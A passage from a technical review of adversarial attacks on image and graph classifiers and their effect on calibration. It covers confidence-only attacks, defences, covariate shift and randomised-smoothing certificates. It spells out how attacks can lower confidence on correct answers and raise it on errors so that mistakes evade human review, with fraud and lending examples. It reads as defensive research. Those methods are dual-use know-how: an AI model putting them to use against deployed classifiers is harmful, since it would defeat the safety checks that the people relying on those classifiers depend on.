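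A defence that shows none of the five signs may still obfuscate gradients. Athalye and colleagues say the list may not cover every case, but researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it is not sufficient, particularly for defences that add random noise to a network.

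By 2020, designers of defences usually tested them against adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge of the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless broke thirteen defences from leading conferences that had been tested this way. The thirteen illustrate a range of strategies and are not a random sample, so they don't give a failure rate for defences in general. The 2018 audit comes closer to giving one because it covered every paper of its kind at a single conference. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

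According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, the creators of AutoAttack ran this automated attack on more than 50 defended models. Robust accuracy was lower than first reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

### Problems specific to calibration

As with the text attacks, the stopping rule can decide the calibration figure, even for an attack that finds every error. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 2 on every image, and each step of an attack lowers the margin by 0.7. The budget allows ten steps. The tester can stop at the first error or continue:

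| Steps taken | Margin | Accuracy | Confidence in the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (first error) | −0.1 | 0% | 52% |
| 5 | −1.5 | 0% | 82% |
| 7 | −2.9 | 0% | 95% |
| 10 | −5.0 | 0% | 99% |

Every row uses the same network and budget. Accuracy is zero throughout, so ECE equals confidence and ranges from 0.52 to 0.99. A system that refers cases below 80% confidence to a person would catch all the errors if the attacker stopped after three steps, but none if the attacker took five or more.

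Robust accuracy often does not show whether a tester used an ordinary attack or one that seeks high-confidence errors. Madry and colleagues ran both versions of an attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss on MNIST. The network's accuracy was 94.0% under the ordinary version and 93.9% under the high-confidence version, which aimed for a much larger margin in favor of the wrong class (κ = 50).

High-confidence errors matter to systems that try to detect attacks. One method in the 2018 audit looked for adversarial images by measuring their distance from neighbouring data, but Athalye and colleagues found that it missed high-confidence ones even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. *Attack as Defense* (2021) proposes a different detector and acknowledges that raising κ might evade it, though the changes to the image would be larger and more noticeable.

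Even an attack that uses its whole budget does not look for the worst calibration error, because it maximises the loss. The usual loss depends only on the probability of the true class. Suppose an attacker can turn a three-class network's output into either of these:

| | True class | Wrong class 1 | Wrong class 2 | Loss | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2.30 | 0.45 |
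| Output B | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 2.12 | 0.86 |

PGD searches for high loss, so with more than two classes it can select one wrong prediction over another that is far more confident. With two classes, a higher loss on a wrong prediction always means higher confidence in it. On images that stay correctly classified, however, PGD lowers confidence, which may make the network look underconfident. The ECE on PGD images is therefore not an upper limit on the ECE that an attacker could cause.

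A stored set of adversarial images can be a weak test of a network it wasn't made on. Madry and colleagues trained a network with PGD that classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, then tested it on three sets made with seven steps of PGD. Its accuracy was 50.0% on images made by attacking the network itself, 64.2% on images made on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% on images made on a copy with ordinary training. A tester with only the last set would conclude that attacks hardly affect the network and measure calibration on images scarcely harder than clean ones. Stronger attacks don't necessarily make better stored sets, since Kurakin and colleagues found that images from multi-step attacks transfer less well between networks than images from single-step attacks.

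Calibration at one perturbation budget does not predict calibration in fog or with a new camera. Brightening a photograph by a tenth of the full range changes every pixel value by about 26 out of 255, more than three times the usual budget of 8, yet the picture looks much the same to a person. Smaller natural changes fit within the budget but almost never alter the image in the direction that harms the classifier most. Results at one budget also may not carry over to others. Kurakin and colleagues observed that networks trained at a single value of ε became robust only to that value, and recommended drawing a new value at random for each training image.

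### What a sound test reports

Athalye and colleagues ask the designers of a defence to make a precise, testable claim that states what the attacker knows, which changes the attacker may make, and what accuracy the defence keeps under those conditions. The designers should release the code and the trained network, and should attack the finished defence with methods built for it. Limits on the attacker's computing time don't belong in the claim. If one network takes ten seconds per image to fool and another takes one second, but the same changes fool both, they are equally robust.

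They also recommend running several attacks and scoring each image by the most damaging one. Suppose one attack fools a network on every image in the first half of a test set, and another fools it on every image in the second half. The network may score 50% under either attack alone, but its accuracy is 0% against an attacker who tries both.

This rule doesn't transfer directly to ECE, because a single image has no ECE. The Brier score and log loss are averages over images, so a tester can take the worst value for each image and average those. For ECE, the tester has to decide what to keep when several attacks succeed, such as the most confident error, and say so. A calibration report should also give:

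- the attack's objective and its stopping rule
- the temperature used during the attack and the one used for scoring
- results at several budgets, including zero
- accuracy, and the average confidence on right and wrong predictions separately.

A reader can use these figures to tell whether a low ECE under attack comes from good calibration, a weak attack or a search that stopped early.

### Cheap attacks as a screen

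Single-step attacks are still useful for quickly rejecting a claim that a network is robust. FGSM needs only one gradient per image, and any error it finds is real. For example, it cut the accuracy of Madry and colleagues' ordinary network from 95.2% to 32.7%. Madry and colleagues also note that at small perturbation budgets the loss is often nearly linear, so FGSM finds nearly the same images as PGD.

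To monitor training with a slightly stronger check, Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on one small batch of training images after each pass through the data. A sudden drop in accuracy on this check revealed catastrophic overfitting. Stopping there left the network with 38.9% accuracy under the full PGD test instead of zero, although its clean accuracy was only 71.1%. They argue that weak attacks can be good enough for training, but that testing requires many steps and several starting points.

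### Practice in 2025 and 2026

According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is still the standard test for image classifiers. Lu and colleagues used it on CLIP in 2025. Accuracy under PGD with a fixed number of steps is also a standard measure, but *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that such results are particularly sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation.

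*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) gives an example of a careful accuracy test. It cites a 2019 checklist by Carlini and others, which calls for adaptive attacks, a varied set of attacks and evidence that each attack has converged. It runs AutoAttack at several budgets on 1,024 validation images per model. With that many images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to compare most defences. The same sample would be too small to detect small differences in calibration, as simulations by Roelofs and colleagues showed.

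*Auto-ART* describes reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving". It cites work showing that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at certain batch sizes and learning rates. It also reports a dispute about defences that use a diffusion model, an image generator, to clean each image before classifying it. Critics found that testers had overstated the robustness of these defences by cleaning each image only once and by calculating gradients incorrectly through the random steps. Versions that clean an image several times and take a majority vote also collapsed under attack.

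## Attacks that change confidence and leave the prediction alone

A calibration attack alters an input within a perturbation budget to change the classifier's confidence while keeping the predicted class the same. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack are designed to cause misclassification, and any harm they do to calibration is a by-product.

Accuracy tests can't detect an attack that changes only a classifier's confidence, because accuracy depends only on the predicted class. If a network correctly labels a scan "healthy" with 95% confidence and an altered copy "healthy" with 51%, both predictions count as correct in robust accuracy. *CalCErt* (2026), which studies medical images, notes that a model can stay correct while its confidence becomes far too high or too low.

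### Putting the errors on top

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, set out to ruin the order of a network's confidences. Their attack moves correct predictions towards the decision boundary and wrong ones away from it. For each image, it does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the confidence with respect to the pixels.
2. If the prediction is correct, move every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers confidence. If it is wrong, move every pixel in the direction that raises confidence.
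3. If the predicted class has changed, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If every attempt fails, leave the image alone.

The attack was tested on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The metric was the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted cases, averaged over all levels of coverage (the fraction of cases accepted). The worst possible value is e(1 + ln(1/e)), where e is the network's error rate. It occurs when every error ranks above every correct answer in confidence, so that the error rate among accepted cases is 1 until coverage reaches e, and e divided by the coverage after that. A random ranking would give e, which is between 0.22 and 0.24 for these networks.

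| Network, attacked with full access | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.069 | 0.292 | 0.553 | 0.558 |
| EfficientNet-B0, adversarially trained | 0.073 | 0.145 | 0.570 | 0.574 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.070 | 0.269 | 0.555 | 0.582 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNet-50s | 0.063 | 0.134 | 0.511 | 0.556 |

At ε = 0.005, about 1.3 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image, the attack almost completely reversed EfficientNet-B0's confidence ranking. Nearly all of the model's most confident 20% of predictions were wrong, although its accuracy was still 77.67%. Its Brier score rose from 0.322 to 0.815. Galil and El-Yaniv did not measure ECE.

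The smaller budget is less realistic. A change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one brightness step, so saving the picture as an ordinary image file would round it away.

At the smaller budget, adversarial training and the ensemble each halved the damage. Galil and El-Yaniv's conclusion that adversarial training gives no significant protection therefore holds only at the larger budget. The attack also worked without access to the network's weights. Using ten ResNet-50s as substitutes and only the predicted labels from EfficientNet-B0, they raised EfficientNet-B0's average error rate from 0.069 to 0.301 with a budget of 0.05.

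### Four objectives

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, measured the effect on calibration itself. Write pₖ for the probability of the predicted class k. They define four attacks:

- The underconfidence attack minimises pₖ − max_{j≠k} pⱼ, the lead of the predicted class over the runner-up.
- The overconfidence attack minimises 1 − pₖ.
- The maximum-miscalibration attack uses the underconfidence attack on correct predictions and the overconfidence attack on wrong ones.
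- The random-confidence attack draws a target between 1/K and 1 for each image and pushes the confidence towards it.

All four attacks must keep the predicted class the same. The search tries a small change to the image and keeps it only if the objective falls and the class is unchanged.

Suppose a ten-class network is right on 800 of 1,000 images, and a system refers every case with confidence below 0.8 to a person. If each attack fully succeeded, the results would be:

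| Attack | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | Cases referred | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfidence | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Overconfidence | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 200 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.1 | 1 | 0.92 | 800 | 200 |
| Random confidence | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.29 | about 778 | about 44 |

Under maximum miscalibration, the system sends people every case it got right and accepts every case it got wrong.

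The 0.92 is the highest ECE possible for this network. ECE cannot exceed the average distance between each confidence and its outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), because grouping predictions can only cancel errors. A correct prediction has a confidence of at least 1/K, so its distance is at most 1 − 1/K. A wrong prediction's distance is at most 1. With accuracy q, the ceiling is therefore

q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/K

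For q = 0.8 and K = 10, the ceiling is 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92. An attack reaches it only if its budget lets it push the confidence on every image to its extreme.

### Measured damage

Obadinma and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a ViT on CIFAR-100, on Caltech-101 (photographs of 101 kinds of object) and on a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They attacked 500 test images from each collection with a maximum-norm budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, which is larger than the usual 8/255. The black-box version adapts Square Attack and allows up to 1,000 steps. The white-box version adapts PGD and takes ten. The table gives ECE, averaged over three training runs:

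| Model and data | Accuracy | Before | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Random | Maximum | Maximum, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.558 | 0.606 | 0.187 |
| ResNet, Caltech-101 | 0.966 | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.344 | 0.397 | 0.375 |
| ResNet, signs | 0.972 | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.399 | 0.419 | 0.226 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.935 | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.549 | 0.616 | 0.260 |
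| ViT, Caltech-101 | 0.961 | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.364 | 0.415 | 0.488 |
| ViT, signs | 0.947 | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.454 | 0.519 | 0.302 |

In the black-box tests, the maximum miscalibration attack did the most harm in five of the six cases. Most of that harm came from lowering confidence on correct answers, which make up 88% to 97% of the predictions.

The overconfidence attack did little harm to calibration because confidence was already high. If every confidence were 1, ECE would equal the error rate, which is about 0.12 for the ResNet on CIFAR-100, so the attack would do more harm to a less accurate model. In four of the six cases it improved ECE, because those models had been underconfident.

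Raising confidence takes more queries than lowering it. For CIFAR-100 images on which the ResNet was about 90% confident, lowering the confidence by ten points took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it to 99% took 36.5. For the ViT, lowering confidence took 20 queries and raising it took 884, and its confidence reached only 97%. The softmax partly explains the difference. In a two-class network, the gap between the logits is 1.4 at 80% confidence, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, so going from 90% to 99% requires about three times as large a change in the gap as going from 90% to 80%.

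The random-confidence attack produced higher calibration errors than random confidences should. If the ResNet's confidences on CIFAR-100 had been spread evenly between 0.01 and 1, regardless of whether its predictions were right, its ECE would have been about 0.39 instead of 0.558. The published algorithm stops early only when the confidence exactly equals its target or reaches an extreme. A search that moves in discrete steps will usually miss the target and continue, which may explain why this attack behaved so much like maximum miscalibration.

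The white-box results probably understate the danger. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, yet the white-box version did less damage in five of the six cases. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign of a weak attack. Obadinma and colleagues explain that the gradient steps that change confidence most also tend to change the class, so they discard part of each step at random, which leaves mostly small changes in confidence.

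### Why the attacks fall short of the ceiling

For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, the ceiling is 1 − 0.881/100 = 0.991, well above the measured 0.606. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of iterations. But in their tests ECE began to level off after about 500 iterations, so more would probably raise it only slightly.

The underconfidence objective is a more likely cause. An attack meets it once the top two classes are nearly tied. If those two classes hold almost all the probability, confidence is still about 0.5. If correct answers had confidence 0.5 and wrong ones had confidence 1, ECE would be 1 − 0.881 × 0.5 = 0.56, close to what the attack achieved.

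*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this flaw and replaces the objective. The paper attacks graph neural networks, which classify items such as accounts in a payment network partly by their links to other items. The attacker adds or removes links. The new objective measures how far all the class probabilities are from an even spread, so the attack keeps evening them out after the top two classes tie.

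A link in a graph is either present or absent, so it is harder to keep the predicted class fixed when changing links than when changing pixels. When Dang and colleagues applied the older objective to graphs, many attempts failed, mainly at confidences around 0.55, because changing a single link could flip the class. Their version explores several sequences of changes at once, and if the class flips, it switches to restoring the original class before lowering confidence further. They report large increases in ECE with accuracy preserved.

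They also derive a link between vulnerability and higher accuracy and more classes. The same pattern appears in an underconfidence attack that lowers every confidence to 1/K, where K is the number of classes. If accuracy is q, ECE is then q − 1/K, which rises with q and with K.

Confidence on photographs can also fall far below one half. Cheng and colleagues altered a photograph of a Samoyed with a budget of 0.03, and a ResNet-50 still labelled it correctly, but with 2.3% confidence. No other class can have had a higher probability, so the network must have spread its probability over at least 44 classes. An ordinary attack with the same budget made the network label the dog "Eskimo" with 76% confidence.

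### Detection and transfer

Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors that look for traces of tampering in an image or in the network's features. On CIFAR-100, a detector based on spatial frequencies separated ordinary Square Attack images from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. The AUROC fell to 0.71 for the underconfidence version of the attack and to 0.52, close to chance, for the overconfidence version. The 0.52 is less alarming than it looks because many of the "attacked" images had hardly changed. The median overconfidence attack on the ResNet took one query, since the confidence was already close to 1. On traffic signs altered with the white-box attacks, the same detector had an AUROC of at least 0.94.

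Images made to lower the ViT's confidence also lowered the ResNet's, whose mean on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.916 to 0.780 with the black-box version and 0.729 with the white-box version. When the two networks' probabilities were averaged, white-box images made on the ViT raised the pair's ECE only slightly, from 0.028 to 0.048, but greatly reduced its accuracy. Accuracy was at least 0.892 before the attack and at most 0.685 after it, where the upper bound is the pair's mean confidence on the attacked images, 0.637, plus its ECE. Accuracy could fall because the attack kept the ViT's predictions fixed but not the pair's.

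### Defences and their costs

Obadinma and colleagues tested existing defences and two of their own against the black-box maximum-miscalibration attack. These are results for the ResNet-50:

| Defence | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Clean ECE | Attacked ECE | Signs accuracy | Clean ECE | Attacked ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.972 | 0.019 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.972 | 0.019 | 0.396 |
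| Spline recalibration | 0.876 | 0.020 | 0.681 | 0.972 | 0.018 | 0.129 |
| Misleading output scores (AAA) | 0.880 | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.972 | 0.023 | 0.071 |
| PGD adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.962 | 0.017 | 0.160 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 | 0.968 | 0.020 | 0.324 |
| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.972 | 0.019 | 0.097 |

Good calibration on clean images did not ensure good calibration under attack. On CIFAR-100, spline recalibration, which fits a smooth curve to held-out results, had the lowest ECE on clean images and the highest under attack. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a similar result for the confidence that language models state in words, where a better-calibrated elicitation method was no less vulnerable.

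The team's own proposals include training on calibration attacks. This method generates an underconfident and an overconfident version of every image in a batch and adds the losses on the two. It protected the ResNet less than ordinary adversarial training did, perhaps because its examples come from the weak white-box attack. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about four points. Ordinary adversarial training lowered it by about nine, although the team writes in the paper's discussion that ordinary adversarial training does not compromise clean accuracy.

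Three defended networks from the RobustBench leaderboard had ECEs of 0.209 to 0.248 under attack on CIFAR-100. Their ECEs on clean images were already 0.137 to 0.190, and they classified only 62% to 69% of those images correctly.

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) slightly alters the network's output scores so that an attacker who searches for adversarial images by querying the network moves in the wrong direction. The adversarial images may still exist, as with gradient masking, and an attacker who has the network's weights could ignore the altered scores.

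Compression scaling, the team's other proposal, had the lowest ECE under attack in most of their tests. It divides the confidence scale into 15 equal bands and maps all confidences into the top three or four, on the assumption that an accurate classifier should be confident. With three bands, every confidence is above 0.8. This nearly guarantees a low ECE for an accurate network. Even if an attack left every correct CIFAR-100 answer at 0.8 and every wrong one at 1, the ResNet's ECE would be only about 0.30.

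Compression scaling does not restore the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, and because it leaves no confidence below 0.8, a system that refers cases below that threshold would refer nothing. Obadinma and colleagues argue that the ranking mostly survives because overconfidence attacks rarely push wrong answers to extreme confidence. Their results for the ResNet on CIFAR-100 contradict this. Its mean confidence under the overconfidence attack was 0.996, so even its wrong answers must have averaged about 0.97. Compression scaling would also fail under ordinary shift. If fog cut accuracy to 50%, confidences above 0.8 would mean an ECE of at least 0.3.

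### Who could carry out such an attack

The maximum-miscalibration attack needs the true label of every image, because it treats right and wrong predictions differently. Few adversaries would have all those labels and be able to alter every input. The ECE of 0.606 therefore measures how badly calibration can fail within the budget more than how badly it is likely to fail in a deployed system. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that their attack has the same requirement, and suggest that an attacker could use another accurate model's predictions in place of the labels.

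The underconfidence attack needs no labels, and in every black-box test it produced at least 88% of the ECE of the maximum-miscalibration attack. Its practical effect is different, because it floods reviewers with cases the model got right, whereas an attacker needs labels to slip errors past them.

An operator can detect a large attack on confidence even if predictions, and therefore accuracy, stay the same. Measuring mean confidence requires no labels, and under the maximum-miscalibration attack the ResNet's mean confidence on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.916 to 0.502, a drop that anyone monitoring it would notice. An operator who has the labels needed to measure accuracy could also measure calibration. This weakens the usual reason given for leaving predictions alone, which is that a fall in accuracy would alert the operator.

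A few altered inputs would be much harder to spot, and attackers often know the true labels of their own inputs. Dang and colleagues describe a fraudster whose account the model already mistakes for legitimate, and who links it to trusted accounts to make the model more confident. Another fraudster might link to a mixture of honest and fraudulent accounts, so that the model still flags the account but its fraud score falls from 99% to 60%, too low to trigger an automatic response. Galil and El-Yaniv describe an attack that doesn't require knowing the true labels. An attacker who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence whenever it predicts that a borrower will repay, and lower it whenever it predicts a default.

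## What can be proved about calibration on changed inputs

Unlike an experiment, a proof about calibration can cover untested inputs, as long as its assumptions hold for them. Statistical arguments show when calibration carries over to a new population of inputs, and certificates bound how much an attacker can change a classifier's scores within a perturbation budget.

### When only the mix of inputs changes

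Suppose a network gives a confidence of 0.8 to every image from two equally common groups, and is right on 90% of the first group and 70% of the second. It is right on 80% overall, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the second group grows to 90% of the images, accuracy falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.72, and the network is overconfident by 0.08. The images in each group and their correct labels are unchanged, so this is a pure covariate shift.

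Calibration fails here because the accuracy at a given confidence is the average chance of being right over all the inputs that receive that confidence, and a new mix of inputs changes that average. But accuracy in this example stays between 0.7 and 0.9 whatever the mix, so the calibration error can't exceed 0.1.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that under covariate shift, a given output is as well calibrated on the new (target) data as on the original (source) data if and only if the inputs that receive it have the same average true class probabilities in both. In their example, the inputs are single numbers, centred on −0.5 in the source data and +0.5 in the target data. At both −1 and +1, the model gives the first class a probability of 0.75, but the true probability is 0.5. The shift makes +1 more common and −1 rarer, but the error stays at 0.25 because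 it is the same at both points.

A model would stay calibrated under any covariate shift if its confidence on each input equaled the probability that it classifies that input correctly. In the two-group example, it would give 0.9 to the first group and 0.7 to the second. The expected accuracy on inputs with confidence p would then be p, whatever the mix of inputs.

Proper scoring rules give such a model a better score. On the original mix, the two-outcome Brier score (lower is better) is 0.16 for the network that always gives 0.8 and 0.15 for one that gives 0.9 and 0.7. With unlimited data, a flexible enough network and perfect optimisation, minimising a proper loss would produce the right probabilities for every input that occurs in training.

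In practice, training leaves some calibration error, and it tends to do so where a shift can do the most harm, because the loss weights each error by how common the input is in the training data. If confidence is off by 0.3 on a group that makes up a thousandth of that data, the error adds 0.001 × 0.3² = 0.00009 to the Brier score. If the group later becomes half of the inputs, the same error adds 0.045. The loss does not constrain confidence on inputs that never occur in training.

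### Importance weighting

A developer who knows how the mix has changed can make labelled source data stand in for the target. Write p(x) for the frequency of input x in the source data, q(x) for its frequency in the target data, and L(x, y) for the loss on x when its label is y. The average loss on the target is

Σ q(x) P(y | x) L(x, y) = Σ p(x) P(y | x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · L(x, y)

where the sums run over all inputs and labels. The right-hand side is an average over source data in which each example has the weight q(x)/p(x). The derivation assumes covariate shift, because it uses the same P(y | x) for both populations.

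In the two-group example, the weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the easy group and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the hard one. Among 1,000 labelled source images, the network classifies 450 easy and 350 hard ones correctly. The weighted count of correct images is 450 × 0.2 + 350 × 1.8 = 720, which gives the target accuracy of 0.72 without target labels. Fitting a temperature to the weighted loss would lower the network's confidence to about 0.72. According to Dong and colleagues, most methods for calibration under covariate shift use such weights.

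The method fails if some target inputs never occur in the source data. If the source data contains only daytime photographs, p(x) is zero for every night scene, so the ratio is infinite and there is no source example to apply it to.

Even with full overlap, the developer rarely knows the ratios. One way to estimate them is to train a second classifier to distinguish target inputs from source inputs. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and assigns an input probability d of coming from the target, the input's weight is d/(1 − d). This works only if the second classifier is calibrated, and small errors in d change the largest weights most. Raising d from 0.98 to 0.99, for example, raises the weight from 49 to 99. In the two-group example, a developer who thought the hard group had grown to 70% instead of 90% would estimate an accuracy of 0.76 and leave half of the overconfidence uncorrected.

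Correct weights can still give a very noisy estimate. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 source images come from the hard group, which makes up 90% of the target. Those 10 images each have a weight of 90, and the other 990 have weights of about 0.1. A standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², gives an effective sample size of about 12 for the 1,000 labels, and the estimated accuracy has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. More generally, Dong and colleagues describe importance weighting as unstable when the ratios are large or unbounded.

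Finally, the weights depend only on the inputs. If the network's accuracy on the hard group also drops from 70% to 50% because the relation between images and labels has changed, the true target accuracy is 0.54, but the weighted estimate is still 0.72.

Dong and colleagues' method avoids the ratios by training the network to satisfy their condition directly. To do this, it estimates the true class probabilities for target inputs with an extra output layer trained on source labels. These estimates may be wrong on unfamiliar inputs for the same reasons that the network's confidence may be wrong.

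### The limits of unlabelled data

Unlabelled target inputs reveal q(x) but not how often the network classifies them correctly. Suppose it assigns a confidence of 0.8 to each of 1,000 new images. It could be right on 80% of them or on 30%, with the same source data and the same images in both cases. Any method that uses only these data must return the same accuracy estimate in both cases, so the estimate is off by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of them.

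The covariate shift assumption rules out one of these worlds only where the source and target populations overlap. If the classifier has an accuracy of 0.75 on the 80% of target inputs that resemble source data, and the other 20% resemble nothing in the source data, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80. Narrowing this range requires either some target labels or a further assumption, such as that accuracy changes smoothly between similar inputs. For an accuracy of about 0.72, labeling 100 randomly chosen target inputs would give an estimate with a standard error of 4.5 percentage points, whatever the kind of shift.

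### Calibration across several domains

Labelled data from several places are another source of evidence. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) considers a classifier that gives some patients a 0.9 probability of being ill. If 85% of these patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be relying on something that differs between hospitals, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays. If patients with marked X-rays are ill more often in one hospital than in the other, no single confidence for marked X-rays can be right in both.

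Wald and colleagues call a classifier invariant if each of its outputs corresponds to the same frequency of illness in every training domain. A classifier that is calibrated in every training domain is invariant. They also prove a converse, that a single correction to an invariant classifier's outputs can calibrate it in all the training domains without raising its mean squared error in any of them.

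A classifier that is calibrated in each domain is also calibrated on any mixture of the domains. If 80% of the predictions at confidence 0.8 are right in hospital A and 80% in hospital B, then 80% are right in any combination of their patients. Calibration on the pooled data doesn't guarantee calibration in each domain, as the two-group example shows if each group comes from a different hospital. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, found this problem with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. They treated the clean images and each of the 75 corrupted sets as separate domains and fitted one temperature to the pooled data. The network was much worse calibrated on individual domains than its pooled results suggested.

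Wald and colleagues need stronger assumptions to prove anything about domains outside the mixture. Their main theorem concerns a linear classifier for two classes, with every feature normally distributed within each class. Some features behave the same way in all domains, while the relation between the label and the other d features, called spurious, changes between domains. A classifier that is calibrated on more than 2d training domains must give the spurious features zero weight, which makes it calibrated on every domain of this kind, including unseen ones. The theorem excludes degenerate sets of domains, but these have probability zero if the domains vary freely.

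With ten spurious features, the theorem requires at least 21 training domains, with unlimited data from each and exact calibration on each. A deep network may have thousands of features and is not linear in its inputs. Wald and colleagues therefore describe the theory as motivation for their methods rather than a full justification.

Their experiments support the general idea. They trained 300 networks on coloured digits whose colour was a misleading clue. Average ECE across the training domains had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in a new domain where the relation between colour and digit was reversed. On tissue slides, fine-tuning a network to be calibrated in every training hospital raised accuracy at an unseen hospital from 66.7% to 75.8%, although results before fine-tuning varied widely between runs. These results are for accuracy, so they don't directly show that confidence stayed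 calibrated in the new domains.

*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the link between calibration and invariance using multicalibration, which requires a predictor to stay calibrated under every reweighting of the data in a given family. The paper allows the weights to depend on the label as well as the input.

### Randomised smoothing

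An attacker chooses each input individually, so results about populations give little protection. A certificate instead bounds the output for every perturbation of a given input within the budget. Randomised smoothing can produce certificates for networks as large as those used on ImageNet, because it treats the network as a black box and works only with its outputs on noisy copies of the image. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) describes the usual procedure:

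1. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image, many times over, and find the class that the network predicts most often.
2. Run the network on a much larger set of noisy copies, and use the share of votes for that class to calculate a lower bound p on its true probability under the noise.
3. If p is above 0.5, return the class with a certified radius of R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

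Here Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.95, then R = 0.5 × 1.645 = 0.82, and no change with a Euclidean norm below 0.82 can alter the smoothed prediction. The guarantee holds because moving an image slightly moves its noisy copies slightly, so the old and new distributions of copies overlap heavily and most of the votes stay the same. The formula assumes the worst case, in which all the votes for other classes lie in the direction of the attack.

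Voting discards confidence, since a vote cast at 51% counts as much as one cast at 99%. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore average the softmax probabilities of the noisy copies. If the average for a class is z, then for any perturbation of size up to R it stays between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) + R/σ).

For z = 0.8, these bounds are:

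| R/σ | Lowest possible confidence | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |

In practice, z is an estimate from a finite sample, so the bounds are slightly wider.

These bounds use only the average score. Kumar and colleagues show that using the full distribution of scores can give much tighter bounds. Suppose every noisy copy has a score of 0.55. A bound based only on the average must allow for a network that scores 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest, in which case a perturbation of size σ could lower the average to 0.19. If the score is 0.55 everywhere, no perturbation can change the average. A finite sample cannot prove that the score is the same everywhere, but 100,000 copies that all score 0.55 are enough to prove, with an error probability of 0.1%, that the average stays above 0.51 after a perturbation of size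 σ.

### A worst-case Brier score

Calibration is a property of many predictions together, so bounds on each image's confidence do not by themselves bound it. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) bound calibration itself in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*. They first ran their own calibration attacks with a maximum-norm budget of 2/255. These raised the ECE of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 3.7% to as much as 47.2%, and that of an adversarially trained version from 9.0% to 13.5%.

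Their certificate needs two guarantees for each input n: the predicted class cannot change within the budget, and the confidence must stay between a lower bound lₙ and an upper bound uₙ. The attacker then does most harm by lowering confidence on every right answer and raising it on every wrong one as far as the bounds allow. The two-outcome Brier score, which Emde and colleagues call the top-label Brier score, can therefore be at most

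(1/N) × [ Σ over right answers (1 − lₙ)² + Σ over wrong answers uₙ² ].

Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of its inputs and always has a confidence of 0.8. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If an attacker can lower confidence on right answers to 0.6 and raise it on wrong ones to 0.9, the upper bound on the score is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.29.

Emde and colleagues found that the certified score roughly doubled between radius 0 and radius 0.25 for networks smoothed with little noise. It rose by less than half for networks smoothed with more noise, but their scores were already worse at radius 0.

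### Why ECE is harder to bound

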